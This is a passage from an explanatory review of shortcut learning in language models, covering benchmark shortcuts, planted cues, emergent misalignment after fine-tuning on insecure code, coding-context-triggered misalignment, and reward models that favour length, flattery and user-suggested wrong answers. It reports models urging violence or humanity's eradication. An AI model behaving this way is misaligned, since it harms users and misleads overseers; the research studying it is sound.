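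A high score doesn't prove that a model is reasoning. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) examined CLadder, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each question describes which things influence which, gives some probabilities, and asks, for example, whether one event makes another more likely. GPT-5.5 answered 94.7% correctly when it reasoned first. But a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, reached 86.8% after training on features such as the question's length, certain phrases and the first two probabilities. For one type of question, the right answer depends only on whether the wording is positive or negative.

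When Clarke and colleagues deleted the description of what influences what from CLadder's questions, five leading models lost at most 4.2 points, even though a formal solution requires that description. When they deleted some or all of the probabilities, which made the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. The researchers think the models probably learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its data online.

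That is plausible, but the deletions are less conclusive than they seem. Comparing the first two probabilities gives the right answer to many of these questions, and anyone missing the rest of the problem would try that. A model that does so may still use the rest when it's there. Common knowledge about the events might also explain some of the success when the probabilities are deleted.

In a 2026 test of GPT-5.2, the same study found that removing the word "hard" from "hard-working" in one question reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to about 0% over 100 attempts, although the word was irrelevant to the calculation. On this type of question, GPT-5.2 scored 74.9% when it answered directly and 99.1% when it reasoned first, so this sensitivity to wording may mostly affect direct answers. That would fit Grok 4.7's result on inference, but there is still little evidence that reasoning has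 this effect in general.

Clarke and colleagues also tested the models on CounterBench, a similar test from another team. All the commercial models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, which is about chance, and Clarke and colleagues conclude that success on CLadder doesn't carry over. They may be right, but it is odd that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning scored about the same, since they are several generations apart and GPT-5.6 Sol answers very similar questions with over 90% accuracy elsewhere. The cause could instead be the one-word answer format or the way CounterBench defines a correct answer. The random forest, trained only on CLadder's surface features, scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so this test also has surface patterns, but the language models apparently weren't using them.

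## What happens when a language model is fine-tuned on biased data?

A language model fine-tuned on biased data can learn the bias along with the task. A classifier may do well only when a cue is present in the text. A model that writes text can pick up a persona or a political slant from its training examples and show it on unrelated subjects. A model trained to judge answers can score them on length or flattery instead of quality.

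Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less compute, freezes the original weights and learns a small addition, called an adapter, to each of several weight matrices. Each adapter is the product of two thin matrices, which limits the number of independent directions in which it can change the weights. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072 numbers to learn instead of 16.8 million and is limited to 16 directions.

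### Planting a cue in sentiment data

In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. In one version of the data, negative sentences were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In another, positive sentences began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". Singh varied the share of training examples that had the cue, left the others unchanged, and tested the models on unchanged text.

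When fine-tuned on data without the capitalisation cue, Llama classified 93.2% of the clean sentences correctly and Gemma 91.8%. With the cue in 99% of training examples, their accuracy on clean sentences fell to 49.0% and 60.2%, respectively. With the cue in only 90% of examples, Llama still did 14.4 points worse on clean text than on text with the cue, and Gemma 17.4 points worse.

These runs used only 2,000 training examples, so at the 99% setting just 20 lacked the cue. In separate runs with 10,000 examples, Llama scored 69.6% at the same setting, but Gemma hardly improved (61.2%).

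Capitalisation may also be a harsher test than it looks. The widely used version of SST-2 is entirely in lower case, like the positive examples here. If Singh used that version, an unchanged negative sentence carries the cue for "positive", and a model that relied on case alone would classify about half of the clean sentences correctly, as Llama did. Removing the speaker prefix leaves no misleading cue, so a model may be more likely to use the words. Gemma still scored 84.2% on clean text after training with the prefix in 99% of examples.

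Singh explains the difference between the cues by how the models represent them. At regular points during training, Singh fitted two linear probes to each layer, one for the sentiment and one for the cue. The weights of each probe define a direction in the representation, and the entanglement of the two is

entanglement = |task direction · cue direction| / (length of task direction × length of cue direction).

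Entanglement is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between two directions. It is 0 if the directions are perpendicular and 1 if they lie on the same line. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have an entanglement of 0.6.

After training on 10,000 examples, entanglement for capitalisation was 0.28 in Llama and 0.23 in Gemma, but for the speaker prefix it was below 0.01 in both. Probes could still identify the prefix almost perfectly. Singh concludes that a cue does harm when its direction lines up with the task's, and that being readable from the representation isn't enough to make it harmful. This makes sense because a classifier that relies on the task direction will also respond to anything else that lies along it.

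The data support this less well than the contrast suggests. Singh ran a third experiment on MultiNLI, where the cue was word overlap between the two sentences. In Llama's deeper layers, entanglement stayed between about 0.09 and 0.15 during training for both word overlap and the speaker prefix. But the gap between text with the cue and the neutral test set was about 15 points for word overlap and 30 for the prefix, so entanglement doesn't explain why the prefix did more harm.

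Singh also added a penalty on entanglement to the training loss. Accuracy on the neutral test sets rose by 10.0 points in both models for both the capitalisation and word-overlap cues, and fell by 0.2 points in both models for the prefix cue. Separate training runs would rarely agree to a tenth of a point, so this result needs independent replication.

### A persona that comes with the task

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and that advocated eradicating humanity. In a control experiment, the training prompts presented the same flawed code as material for a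 security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain this as shortcut learning. By their account, the way the dataset was built ties a task (writing insecure code) to a persona (someone who hides vulnerabilities on purpose). Every example has both, so the data doesn't show which one the model should learn, and it learns both. In the control, the task is the same but the persona is a teacher, who gives harmless answers to other questions.

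They describe a model's answers as a mixture over personas:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over personas of P(answer | prompt, persona) × P(persona | prompt).

Suppose a model's malicious persona gives a harmful answer 90% of the time and its other personas never do. If fine-tuning raises the probability of the malicious persona from 0.1% to 20%, the rate of harmful answers rises from about 0.1% to 18%.

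On Waterbirds, a network that relies on the background may fail to learn the bird, whereas here the model learns the intended task well but also learns the persona. The minority share is zero because no example shows the task without the persona.

The mixture formula doesn't explain why the persona spreads to other subjects. All the training prompts are about code, so a model could fit them by raising the probability of the malicious persona only for coding prompts. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues instead assume that it rises for every prompt.

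Some models seem to tie the persona to a context. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o that was fine-tuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test, but with a system prompt about coding, it again showed substantial misalignment on two of the eight test questions. Shortcut learning would produce this pattern if the later examples contradicted the persona in ordinary conversation but not in coding.

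### Finding the persona in the weights

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues use their account to look for the persona without knowing in advance what it is. They start from the change that fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix, which a singular value decomposition splits into a sum:

weight change = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term detects one pattern in the layer's input (v) and adds one pattern to its output (u). The singular value σ gives its strength, and the terms run from strongest to weakest. The researchers argue that the first term carries the persona, on three assumptions:

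1. The persona is coherent. It pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, and only the size of the push varies.
2. The task is complex. Insecure code includes many kinds of flaw, so its average push is spread over many directions of similar strength.
3. The link between persona and task is surprising. The pretrained model didn't expect it, so the persona's push is much stronger than the task's.

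They prove that the first term then matches the persona's direction, with a match of at least

1 − 2 × (task strength / persona strength) / √(number of task directions) − sampling error,

where 1 is a perfect match. If the persona's push is five times as strong as the task's and the task uses 16 directions, the match is at least 0.90 before sampling error. If the two are equally strong and the task uses four directions, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing. The third assumption does most of the work here, since a push that is much stronger than everything else will naturally dominate the weight change.

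The GRASP method fine-tunes the model twice. The first run is ordinary fine-tuning with adapters, and GRASP keeps only the strongest direction of each weight change. The second run starts again from the original model and, at every step, subtracts the part of the gradient in that direction. The model keeps whatever it already represented along that direction but can't learn to rely on it more.

| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted effect, ordinary | Unwanted effect, GRASP | Task score, ordinary | Task score, GRASP |
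|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% misaligned | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.7% misaligned | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Right-leaning posts about finance | Political lean 0.473 | 0.397 | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

The task score for insecure code is the share of completions with a vulnerability, and for medical advice it measures how closely the model follows the style of the bad advice it was trained on. Political lean on topics such as immigration runs from 0 (left) to 1 (right) and was 0.336 before fine-tuning.

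GRASP reduced the unwanted effect in all three cases with little loss on the task, but the effects were small to begin with. The misalignment test used 800 answers, so 4.0% is at most 32 answers. The table excludes incoherent answers. With those included, ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code gave 59.1% misaligned answers, so most of what the judge marked as misaligned was incoherent text. In the finance experiment, GRASP did better than ordinary fine-tuning, but the original model had scored 1.69 on financial content, so both kinds of fine-tuning made its advice worse.

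Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, got a different result from a related intervention. Before fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model, Nadaf had it read identical responses, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious. The difference in its activations defined a small set of persona directions. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. But removing them from the weight gradient, which is closer to what GRASP does, had no effect (26.6% against 26.7%).

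GRASP blocks the direction in which fine-tuning changed the weights most, while Nadaf blocks directions that come from activations and account for only 0.3% of the weight change in the models examined. Nadaf also tried blocking a set of directions taken from the weight changes of misaligned models, which is closer to GRASP's method, but the rate of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. GRASP may therefore work less well on other models, or its success may depend on finding a separate direction for each fine-tuning run.

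Nadaf's results also support Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' criticism that editing activations can remove something the task needs. When Nadaf removed the persona directions from the activations, the model stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. In this case the persona and the task may be nearly the same thing, since a model that gives reckless medical advice is already acting as a reckless advisor.

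### Other explanations of emergent misalignment

Domingues and colleagues divide the existing explanations into three groups: a misaligned persona already present in the model, the intent or context that the data imply, and properties of the training process. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues combine the first two. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open because researchers have tested the explanations on different models and data.

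One explanation based on the training process is that a broad change is easier to learn than a narrow one. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises earlier work in which general misalignment was more stable and had a lower loss than misalignment confined to the training task. This would supply the step missing from the mixture formula. Another explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has separate directions for. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes how strengthening one feature then also strengthens others that overlap with it. On this view, a model could become misaligned without any coherent persona in the data.

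Any explanation also has to account for large differences between models. According to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), insecure code causes emergent misalignment in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families only in versions specialised for coding. Nadaf's general-purpose Qwen model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the same code with an educational framing. The educational control, which provides the most direct support for the persona account, therefore failed to reproduce in this model. Nadaf also found that the first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers only about 7% more than the first step on educational code did. If the malicious persona dominated the gradient, as GRASP's third assumption requires, one would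 expect a larger difference.

### Largest directions or smallest?

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, propose nearly the opposite of GRASP. They fine-tune all of a model's weights, split the change in each weight matrix into singular directions, and keep only the strongest ones. This reduced the models' reliance on the spurious feature. If GRASP's account held for these models, the method would have kept that feature and discarded part of what they had learned about the task.

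The researchers tested three models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on four classification tasks, including CivilComments and MultiNLI, and measured the gap in accuracy between majority and minority groups. The gap shrank by 23% to 68% across all 12 combinations of model and task, while accuracy fell by less than two points. The abstract reports up to a fivefold reduction on CivilComments, but the largest reduction in the detailed results is 68%, or about threefold. They call the discarded part the "tail", though it is most of the weight change, because the best results came from keeping only 5% to 20% of the directions. They chose this fraction by measuring the gap, which requires group labels even though the truncation itself doesn't.

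The studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict:

| | Gilligan-Lee and colleagues | Sun and Troitskii |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Adapters of rank 16 or 32 | All weights |
| Task | Writing text | Classifying text |
| Spurious feature | Persona or slant in most or all examples | Natural cue with many exceptions |
| Directions blocked or removed | The strongest one | The weakest 80% to 95% |

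An adapter has almost no tail in Sun and Troitskii's sense. Keeping 5% of the directions in a matrix with 1,000 leaves 50, and an adapter of rank 32 can use at most 32. Both claims could therefore be true of the same model, with a dominant persona in the first direction and weaker cues in much later ones. Sun and Troitskii trained adapters with ranks from 16 to 256 on CivilComments, and none both matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning and reduced the gap.

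The strength of the cue probably matters too, because exceptions cancel part of its effect on the weights. Sun and Troitskii provide some evidence for this. They fine-tuned models on film reviews in which every negative review began with a marker. Accuracy on a test set where the marker was uninformative fell from 88% before fine-tuning to 51% after. In the smallest model, discarding all but the strongest 20% of directions reduced the gap by only about 24%, so the remaining directions still carried most of the marker's effect. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues would expect this of a dominant cue.

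Truncation may also work simply because discarding most of a weight change moves the model back towards its state before it learned the bias. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that this could account for part of the improvement. Keeping random directions worked less well than keeping the strongest, but it also preserves less of the total change, so the comparison is inconclusive. A better control would shrink the whole weight change evenly until it was as small as the truncated one.

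To decide between the accounts, researchers could plant the same cue in one dataset, vary the minority share from zero to about 20%, and train the same model with adapters and with full fine-tuning. They could then remove one band of singular directions at a time from each weight change and measure task accuracy and reliance on the cue, with the evenly shrunken weight change as a control. If the strength of the cue is what matters, its effect should move from the strongest directions to weaker ones as the minority share rises, under both kinds of training. If the kind of training matters more, the effect should appear in different bands for adapters and full fine-tuning, even at the same minority share.

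### Length, formatting and flattery in reward models

Developers also fine-tune language models into reward models, which score answers, and then train chatbots to write answers that score highly. They train the reward model on pairs of answers to the same question, with a label for the answer people preferred. The training loss is usually the logistic loss, where the margin is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score.

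A model trained on preference data can lower its loss by favoring any property that is more common in preferred answers, whether or not that property makes an answer better. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a widely used preference dataset. When only one answer in a pair used a list or similar structure, people preferred that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they preferred it 54.4% of the time.

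The researchers then used a language model to rewrite answers to be longer, more structured, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest of the content roughly the same. They compared the models' choices between the versions with the majority vote of three people. Across the five properties, the models disagreed with people in 39.4% of cases. On average, having more of a property correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and at −0.12 with human choices.

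This is good evidence that reward models overvalue these properties, but the imbalance in the training data only partly explains why. Structure had a larger imbalance than jargon, yet reward models' preferences about it differed from people's only around 15% of the time, because people liked structured answers too. For jargon, the preferences differed more than half the time, even though the imbalance was small. Jargon may be a stand-in for something else that people value, such as expertise, which a simple count of preferred answers can't show.

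Newer models still have this problem. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on pairs in which style favours the answer that people rejected. The models matched human preferences in only 20.3% to 50.7% of cases. Because the pairs were chosen to be minority examples, these figures resemble worst-group accuracy and are a poor estimate of the models' overall error rate. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists other cues that reward models can exploit, including exclamation marks, paragraph breaks and bold text.

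*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers, which avoids having to decide what people value. On questions where a model had given the correct answer its highest score, the test added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The models then favored that answer in 24% to 63% of cases. In another test, putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

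An older reward model was biased towards long answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, were biased against them. The newer models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

Correcting one cue can also increase reliance on another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model with a reward model and subtracted points for length. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training with the same reward model but no length penalty caused neither change. The researchers argue that hedging adds words and reward models give confident answers higher scores, so a length penalty removes hedges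 first. This would explain the rise in confidence, but accuracy may also have fallen because shorter answers leave less room to work out the facts.

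## How can reliance on a spurious feature be detected?

The most direct way to detect reliance on a suspected spurious feature is to change that feature in an input, keep the correct label the same, and see whether the model's answer changes. This only works if the tester already has a particular feature in mind. Otherwise, the usual approach is to find training examples that the model gets wrong or learns slowly, and then work out what they have in common. Both approaches work fairly well on benchmarks with a strong, deliberately added bias, but there is much less evidence about how well they detect subtle biases that nobody added on purpose.

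It helps to separate three claims:

- The feature correlates with the label in the data.
- A simple classifier can read the feature from the model's representation.
- The model uses the feature to choose its answers.

A model does not necessarily rely on a feature that is correlated with the label in its training data or readable from its representations. For example, *UNMASK* reports that the odds of a contradiction in MultiNLI are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present as when it is absent. If a third of the pairs without "never" are contradictions, about 59% of the pairs with it are. A model trained on this dataset could still ignore the word. Similarly, the networks that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on Waterbirds represented the bird well but often answered according to the background, so a feature can be readable without having much influence on the answer.

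### Testing a suspected cue

If the test examples are labeled for the suspected feature, the easiest check is to compute accuracy separately for each group. A large gap suggests reliance on the feature but doesn't prove it, because the minority examples may just be harder. The kind of mistake the model makes is more informative. *UNMASK* takes examples that contain a cue but have some other label, measures how often the model predicts the label associated with the cue, and compares this rate with the rate for examples without the cue. If a model predicts "contradiction" unusually often when "never" appears in a sentence pair that isn't a contradiction, it is probably using the word or something that tends to accompany it.

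A counterfactual edit can separate the cue from whatever accompanies it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turn such edits into a score:

score = share of inputs that switch to the cue's class when the tester adds the cue.

Adebayo and colleagues measure a model's reliance on a cue by adding the cue to inputs that lack it and that the model assigned to a class other than the one associated with the cue. The score is the fraction of these inputs that the model then moves to the cue's class. For example, if pasting a hospital's tag onto 100 X-rays of adult hands makes a model classify 90 of them as children's hands, the score is 0.9. They treat a model as reliant on the cue if its score is above 0.85 and as clean if it is below 0.1.

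Edits can have side effects, such as the rough edges around Xiao and colleagues' pasted objects. Rewriting a sentence to remove a word can change its meaning and therefore its correct label. A negative result also applies only to the feature tested, since a model unaffected by one hospital's tag may still be affected by another's.

### Why a random test split can't reveal the problem

Researchers usually set aside a random part of their data for testing. The cue agrees with the label about as often in the test set as in the training set, so a model that relies on it can still score well. On a random split of Waterbirds, the background-only rule would score about 95%, however large the split. The split would contain some minority examples, so a tester who had labelled the backgrounds could still find the failure. But if the data contained no minority examples, the split couldn't distinguish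 a model that relies on the cue from one that doesn't.

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) audits a popular collection of real and fake news on which published classifiers routinely score above 98%. All 21,417 real articles come from Reuters, and the 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising the publisher, without judging whether the article is true.

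Verma started with a partial-input test, which trains a model on a part of the input that shouldn't be enough to do the task. Gururangan and colleagues did this for natural language inference by hiding the premise. Verma trained a classifier on only each article's "subject" field, and it had a perfect F1 score of 1.000. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged articles that are fake, with recall, the share of fake articles that the classifier flags. The field is enough to identify fake articles because real articles have one of two subjects and fake articles have one of six others.

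The agency's name also predicted the label, appearing in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. About a fifth of the test articles appeared word for word in the training set. Removing the subject field, the agency's name and the duplicates only lowered F1 from 0.994 to 0.981. When Verma also deleted the 1,000 most informative words, F1 was still 0.926. The remaining signal was spread across the publishers' house styles. "Said" and the names of weekdays pointed to real news, and "video" and "featured image" to fake news.

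Verma then trained the models on some subjects and tested them on others. The share of fake articles fell from 46% to 12% in this test, which by itself lowers F1. The table therefore gives F1 after resampling to restore the 46% share. It also gives average precision, which measures how well a model ranks fake articles above real ones without depending on a cut-off.

| Measure | Linear classifier | DistilBERT (a small pretrained language model) |
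|---|---|---|
| F1, random split | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| F1, new subjects | 0.943 | 0.689 |
| Average precision, random split | 0.9995 | 1.0000 |
| Average precision, new subjects | 0.948 | 0.871 |

DistilBERT did better than the linear classifier on the random split but much worse on new subjects, so anyone choosing between them by random-split score would have picked the more fragile model. Splitting the articles by date didn't expose the problem either. The linear classifier's average precision was still 0.996 on later articles, probably because the publishers' styles hardly changed over the period.

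Finally, Verma tested the models on LIAR, a separate collection of political statements rated by fact-checkers. The models ranked false statements above true ones only 54% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This test is weaker evidence than the others, although Verma calls it decisive. The statements average 18 words and the articles 415, so a classifier trained on articles could fail on LIAR for reasons unrelated to publishers.

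In general, testing a model on another dataset can show that the model fails but not why, and it cannot detect reliance on a cue that both datasets share.

Partial-input tests show only that a cue is sufficient to predict the label, and a model with access to the full input may not use that cue. A low score also doesn't prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts. For example, a model given only the hypothesis can't detect that every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise, which is the cue that BERT used in McCoy and colleagues' experiments.

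### Finding minority examples from early mistakes

If nobody knows the cue, the model's own mistakes may help to find it. A network that has learned only the background will misclassify birds in front of the wrong one. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use these mistakes as follows:

1. Train a network in the standard way, but stop after a limited number of epochs (passes through the training data).
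2. Collect the training examples that this network misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Add many copies of each example in the error set to the training data.
4. Train a new network on the enlarged data.

The method improved worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds, from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA, from 57.4% to 69.3% on CivilComments and from 67.9% to 72.6% on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 to 7.6 points.

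The error set itself is much less clean than these results might suggest. The percentages that Liu and colleagues report for Waterbirds imply an error set of about 257 images:

| Group | Training images | Images in the error set |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land (minority) | 56 | 49 |
| Landbird on water (minority) | 184 | 68 |
| Waterbird on water (majority) | 1,057 | 136 |
| Landbird on land (majority) | 3,498 | 4 |

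More than half the images in the error set belong to a majority group. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images, so an undertrained network tends to answer "landbird" even when the background is water. A tester looking for a pattern in the error set might reasonably conclude that the network has trouble with waterbirds, and miss its reliance on the background.

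These majority images were still useful for retraining. Without them in the error set, worst-group accuracy was 80.7%. Replacing every image in the error set with another from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups in the error set matters much more for retraining than the particular images do.

Park and colleagues compared three ways of finding the 240 minority images in Waterbirds. Precision is the share of flagged images that are minority images, and recall is the share of minority images that the method flags. The counts were calculated from their percentages.

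| Source of the flagged images | Flagged | Minority images among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of standard training | 74 | 28 | 38% | 12% |
| Just Train Twice | 239 | 117 | 49% | 49% |
| Errors of a rank-restricted network | 241 | 132 | 55% | 55% |

Flagging 240 images at random would find about 12 minority images, so all three methods do far better than chance. The low recall of standard training fits the earlier evidence on memorisation, since a network no longer misclassifies an exception it has memorised. The rank-restricted network memorises fewer exceptions.

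Even this network missed 45% of the minority images, and nearly half of the images it flagged were false alarms. Results were much better on Colour-MNIST, a simpler dataset, where restricting the rank increased recall from 20% to 96% with a minority share of 5%.

### Separating groups by their outputs

A minority example can be slow to learn without being misclassified. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, therefore group examples by the network's output instead of by whether the answer is right. Their method, SPARE, works as follows:

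1. Train a network for one or two epochs, or somewhat longer if it isn't pretrained.
2. Within each class, cluster the training examples by the network's output. A standard measure of how well separated the clusters are determines their number.
3. Treat small clusters as likely minority groups.
4. Continue training, but sample examples from small clusters more often and examples from large clusters less often.

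Yang and colleagues justify the early clustering with a proof for a two-layer network. At the start of training, such a network behaves almost like a linear model. A spurious feature's contribution to the output then grows in proportion to

(strength of the feature)² × (examples of the class with the feature − examples of the other class with it) / all examples.

In Waterbirds, the second factor is (3,498 − 56) / 4,795 = 0.72 for land backgrounds, which push the output towards "landbird", and (1,057 − 184) / 4,795 = 0.18 for water backgrounds, which push it towards "waterbird". If both backgrounds are equally strong, the outputs for birds on land and birds on water move apart in proportion to 0.72 + 0.18 = 0.90 in each class. Clustering within each class therefore avoids the problem that rare classes cause for Just Train Twice.

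The groups are separable only if the spurious feature is strong enough and the majority group is much larger than the minority group. The proof also shows that, slightly later in training, the groups are separable if the spurious feature is less noisy than the core feature.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, SPARE reached 91.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 83.1% for Just Train Twice. Better detection probably explains the smaller part of this gap. When the researchers applied Just Train Twice's upweighting to the groups SPARE had found, worst-group accuracy was 86.2%, with an uncertainty of 3.6 points. The rest of the gain came from how SPARE samples the groups.

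SPARE also found a cue that nobody had planted. Yang and colleagues trained a network from scratch on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. The network classified many frogs in one cluster as insects, and the insect clusters showed that it associated green leaves with insects. After labelling the backgrounds by hand, the researchers found that SPARE had recovered 92.8% of the minority examples, compared with 82.6% for Just Train Twice. They don't give precision for this comparison, and a method can increase its recall just by flagging more images. Still, this is better evidence that SPARE can discover cues than another result on Waterbirds, because the researchers didn't know the cue in advance.

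### When early errors mislead

The main practical difficulty is deciding how long to train the first network. If it trains too briefly, it makes mistakes of every kind, and if it trains too long, it memorises the minority examples. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice worked well when the first network trained for 40 to 60 epochs and worse outside that range. Liu and colleagues chose the number of epochs and the other settings by checking worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was only 62.5%, lower than with standard training. As few as 119 labelled images were enough for tuning, but someone has to know what the cue is to label them. Just Train Twice is therefore better at finding unlabelled examples of a known problem than at discovering an unknown one. SPARE needs less tuning, but its benchmark experiments also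 used group labels to choose between the first epochs.

Early errors are also uninformative if the network learns the core and spurious features at the same time, as happened in some of Qiu and colleagues' experiments. Sometimes there are too few errors to use. *UNMASK* leaves Just Train Twice out of its CivilComments comparison because BERT misclassified only about 3% of the training comments.

If there are several cues, the errors may reflect only one of them. In the UrbanCars dataset, both the background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, predict whether a car is an urban or a country model. Yang and colleagues measured how much accuracy the retrained network lost when one cue was misleading. When Just Train Twice used errors from the first epoch, the network lost 8.1 points with a misleading background and 13.3 with a misleading object. When it used errors from the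 second epoch, the losses were 23.3 and 5.3 points. Reducing reliance on one cue had apparently increased reliance on the other. With SPARE, the losses were 5.3 and 3.1 points.

A weak cue may leave no visible trace. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, flag an example as a likely minority example if its representation is closer to the average of another class than to the average of its own. They prove that this separates the groups in a simple model with two classes if

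(1 − 2 × minority share) × (size of the spurious feature)² > (size of the core feature)²,

where size means how far a feature moves the representation. When the minority share is 5%, the spurious feature has to be at least 5% larger than the core feature. When it is 30%, it has to be at least 58% larger. Below this threshold, every example is closest to its own class and the method finds nothing. The spurious feature still shifts the class averages, however, so a classifier could rely on it to some extent without the method noticing.

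### Naming the cue

After difficult examples have been listed, somebody still has to work out what they share. Several systems use models trained on images and text to do this. *ViG-Bias* (Marani, Hanini et al., 2024) describes three of them. DOMINO clusters images by their content and type of error, then describes each cluster in words. FACTS does much the same, but first trains a classifier with a strong penalty on large weights, so that it relies more on the cue. Bias-to-Text writes captions for misclassified images and looks for keywords that stand out. SpurLens, discussed earlier, also proposes cues automatically. All of these systems produce hypotheses, and researchers still have to test whether the model uses the proposed cue.

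*UNMASK* combines proposing and testing in one automated procedure for text classifiers:

1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. Another language model checks the code, and the first repairs it if necessary.
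2. The code runs on all the examples, which the procedure has divided into two parts. A pattern survives if it has a statistically significant association with a label in one part, after a correction for the many patterns tested, and again in the other. Further filters remove patterns that are too common within a label, too weak or nearly identical to others.
3. The procedure checks whether the model gives a pattern's label too often when the pattern is present but the correct label is different.
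4. For the remaining patterns, a language model edits examples to remove the pattern and keep the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the meaning. The model under test counts as using the pattern if its probability for the associated label falls significantly and by more than 0.03 on average.

On MultiNLI, the statistical stage selected ten patterns. They include three forms of word overlap associated with entailment, negation associated with contradiction, and length associated with neutral pairs. Researchers had already found all of these cues by hand. The edits confirmed that BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six. Three patterns associated with contradiction affected BERT but not RoBERTa, although both models were trained on the same data.

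Neither model used a pattern that combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though the pattern's odds ratio was 10.01. A strong correlation is therefore a poor guide to what a model uses. This pattern, though highly predictive, may have been too rare to have much effect on training.

In sentiment classification, the statistical stage again selected ten patterns for each of two film-review datasets, with average odds ratios of about 5. Five patterns in one dataset and eight in the other appeared often enough for the researchers to test, and BERT used none of them. The researchers had expected this because words that express sentiment are relevant to the task. The result shows that the procedure doesn't confirm every strong correlation. It is less informative about reliance, because an edit that has to preserve the sentiment may replace "wonderful"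 with a word that the classifier can use just as well.

Some edits also make the original label incorrect, as happened in six of 100 accepted edits that were audited. If a model correctly changed its answer on those six, its average probability for the original label could fall by up to 0.06. That is twice the threshold of 0.03, so an effect only slightly above the threshold would be weak evidence of reliance. When several patterns occur in the same text, the procedure removes them together, so the measured effect of each one can be too large.

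Writing patterns as code has clear advantages. On CivilComments, *UNMASK* found words for six of the eight groups of people labelled in the dataset, without access to those labels. A simpler search for the ten words most associated with toxicity found only insults. But code can't easily express a vague topic or a writing style, such as the house styles in Verma's corpus. *UNMASK* also lists derogatory language among its findings on CivilComments. A classifier for toxic comments arguably should respond to such language, and testing whether a classifier uses a feature can't establish whether that use is appropriate.

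### Looking inside the model

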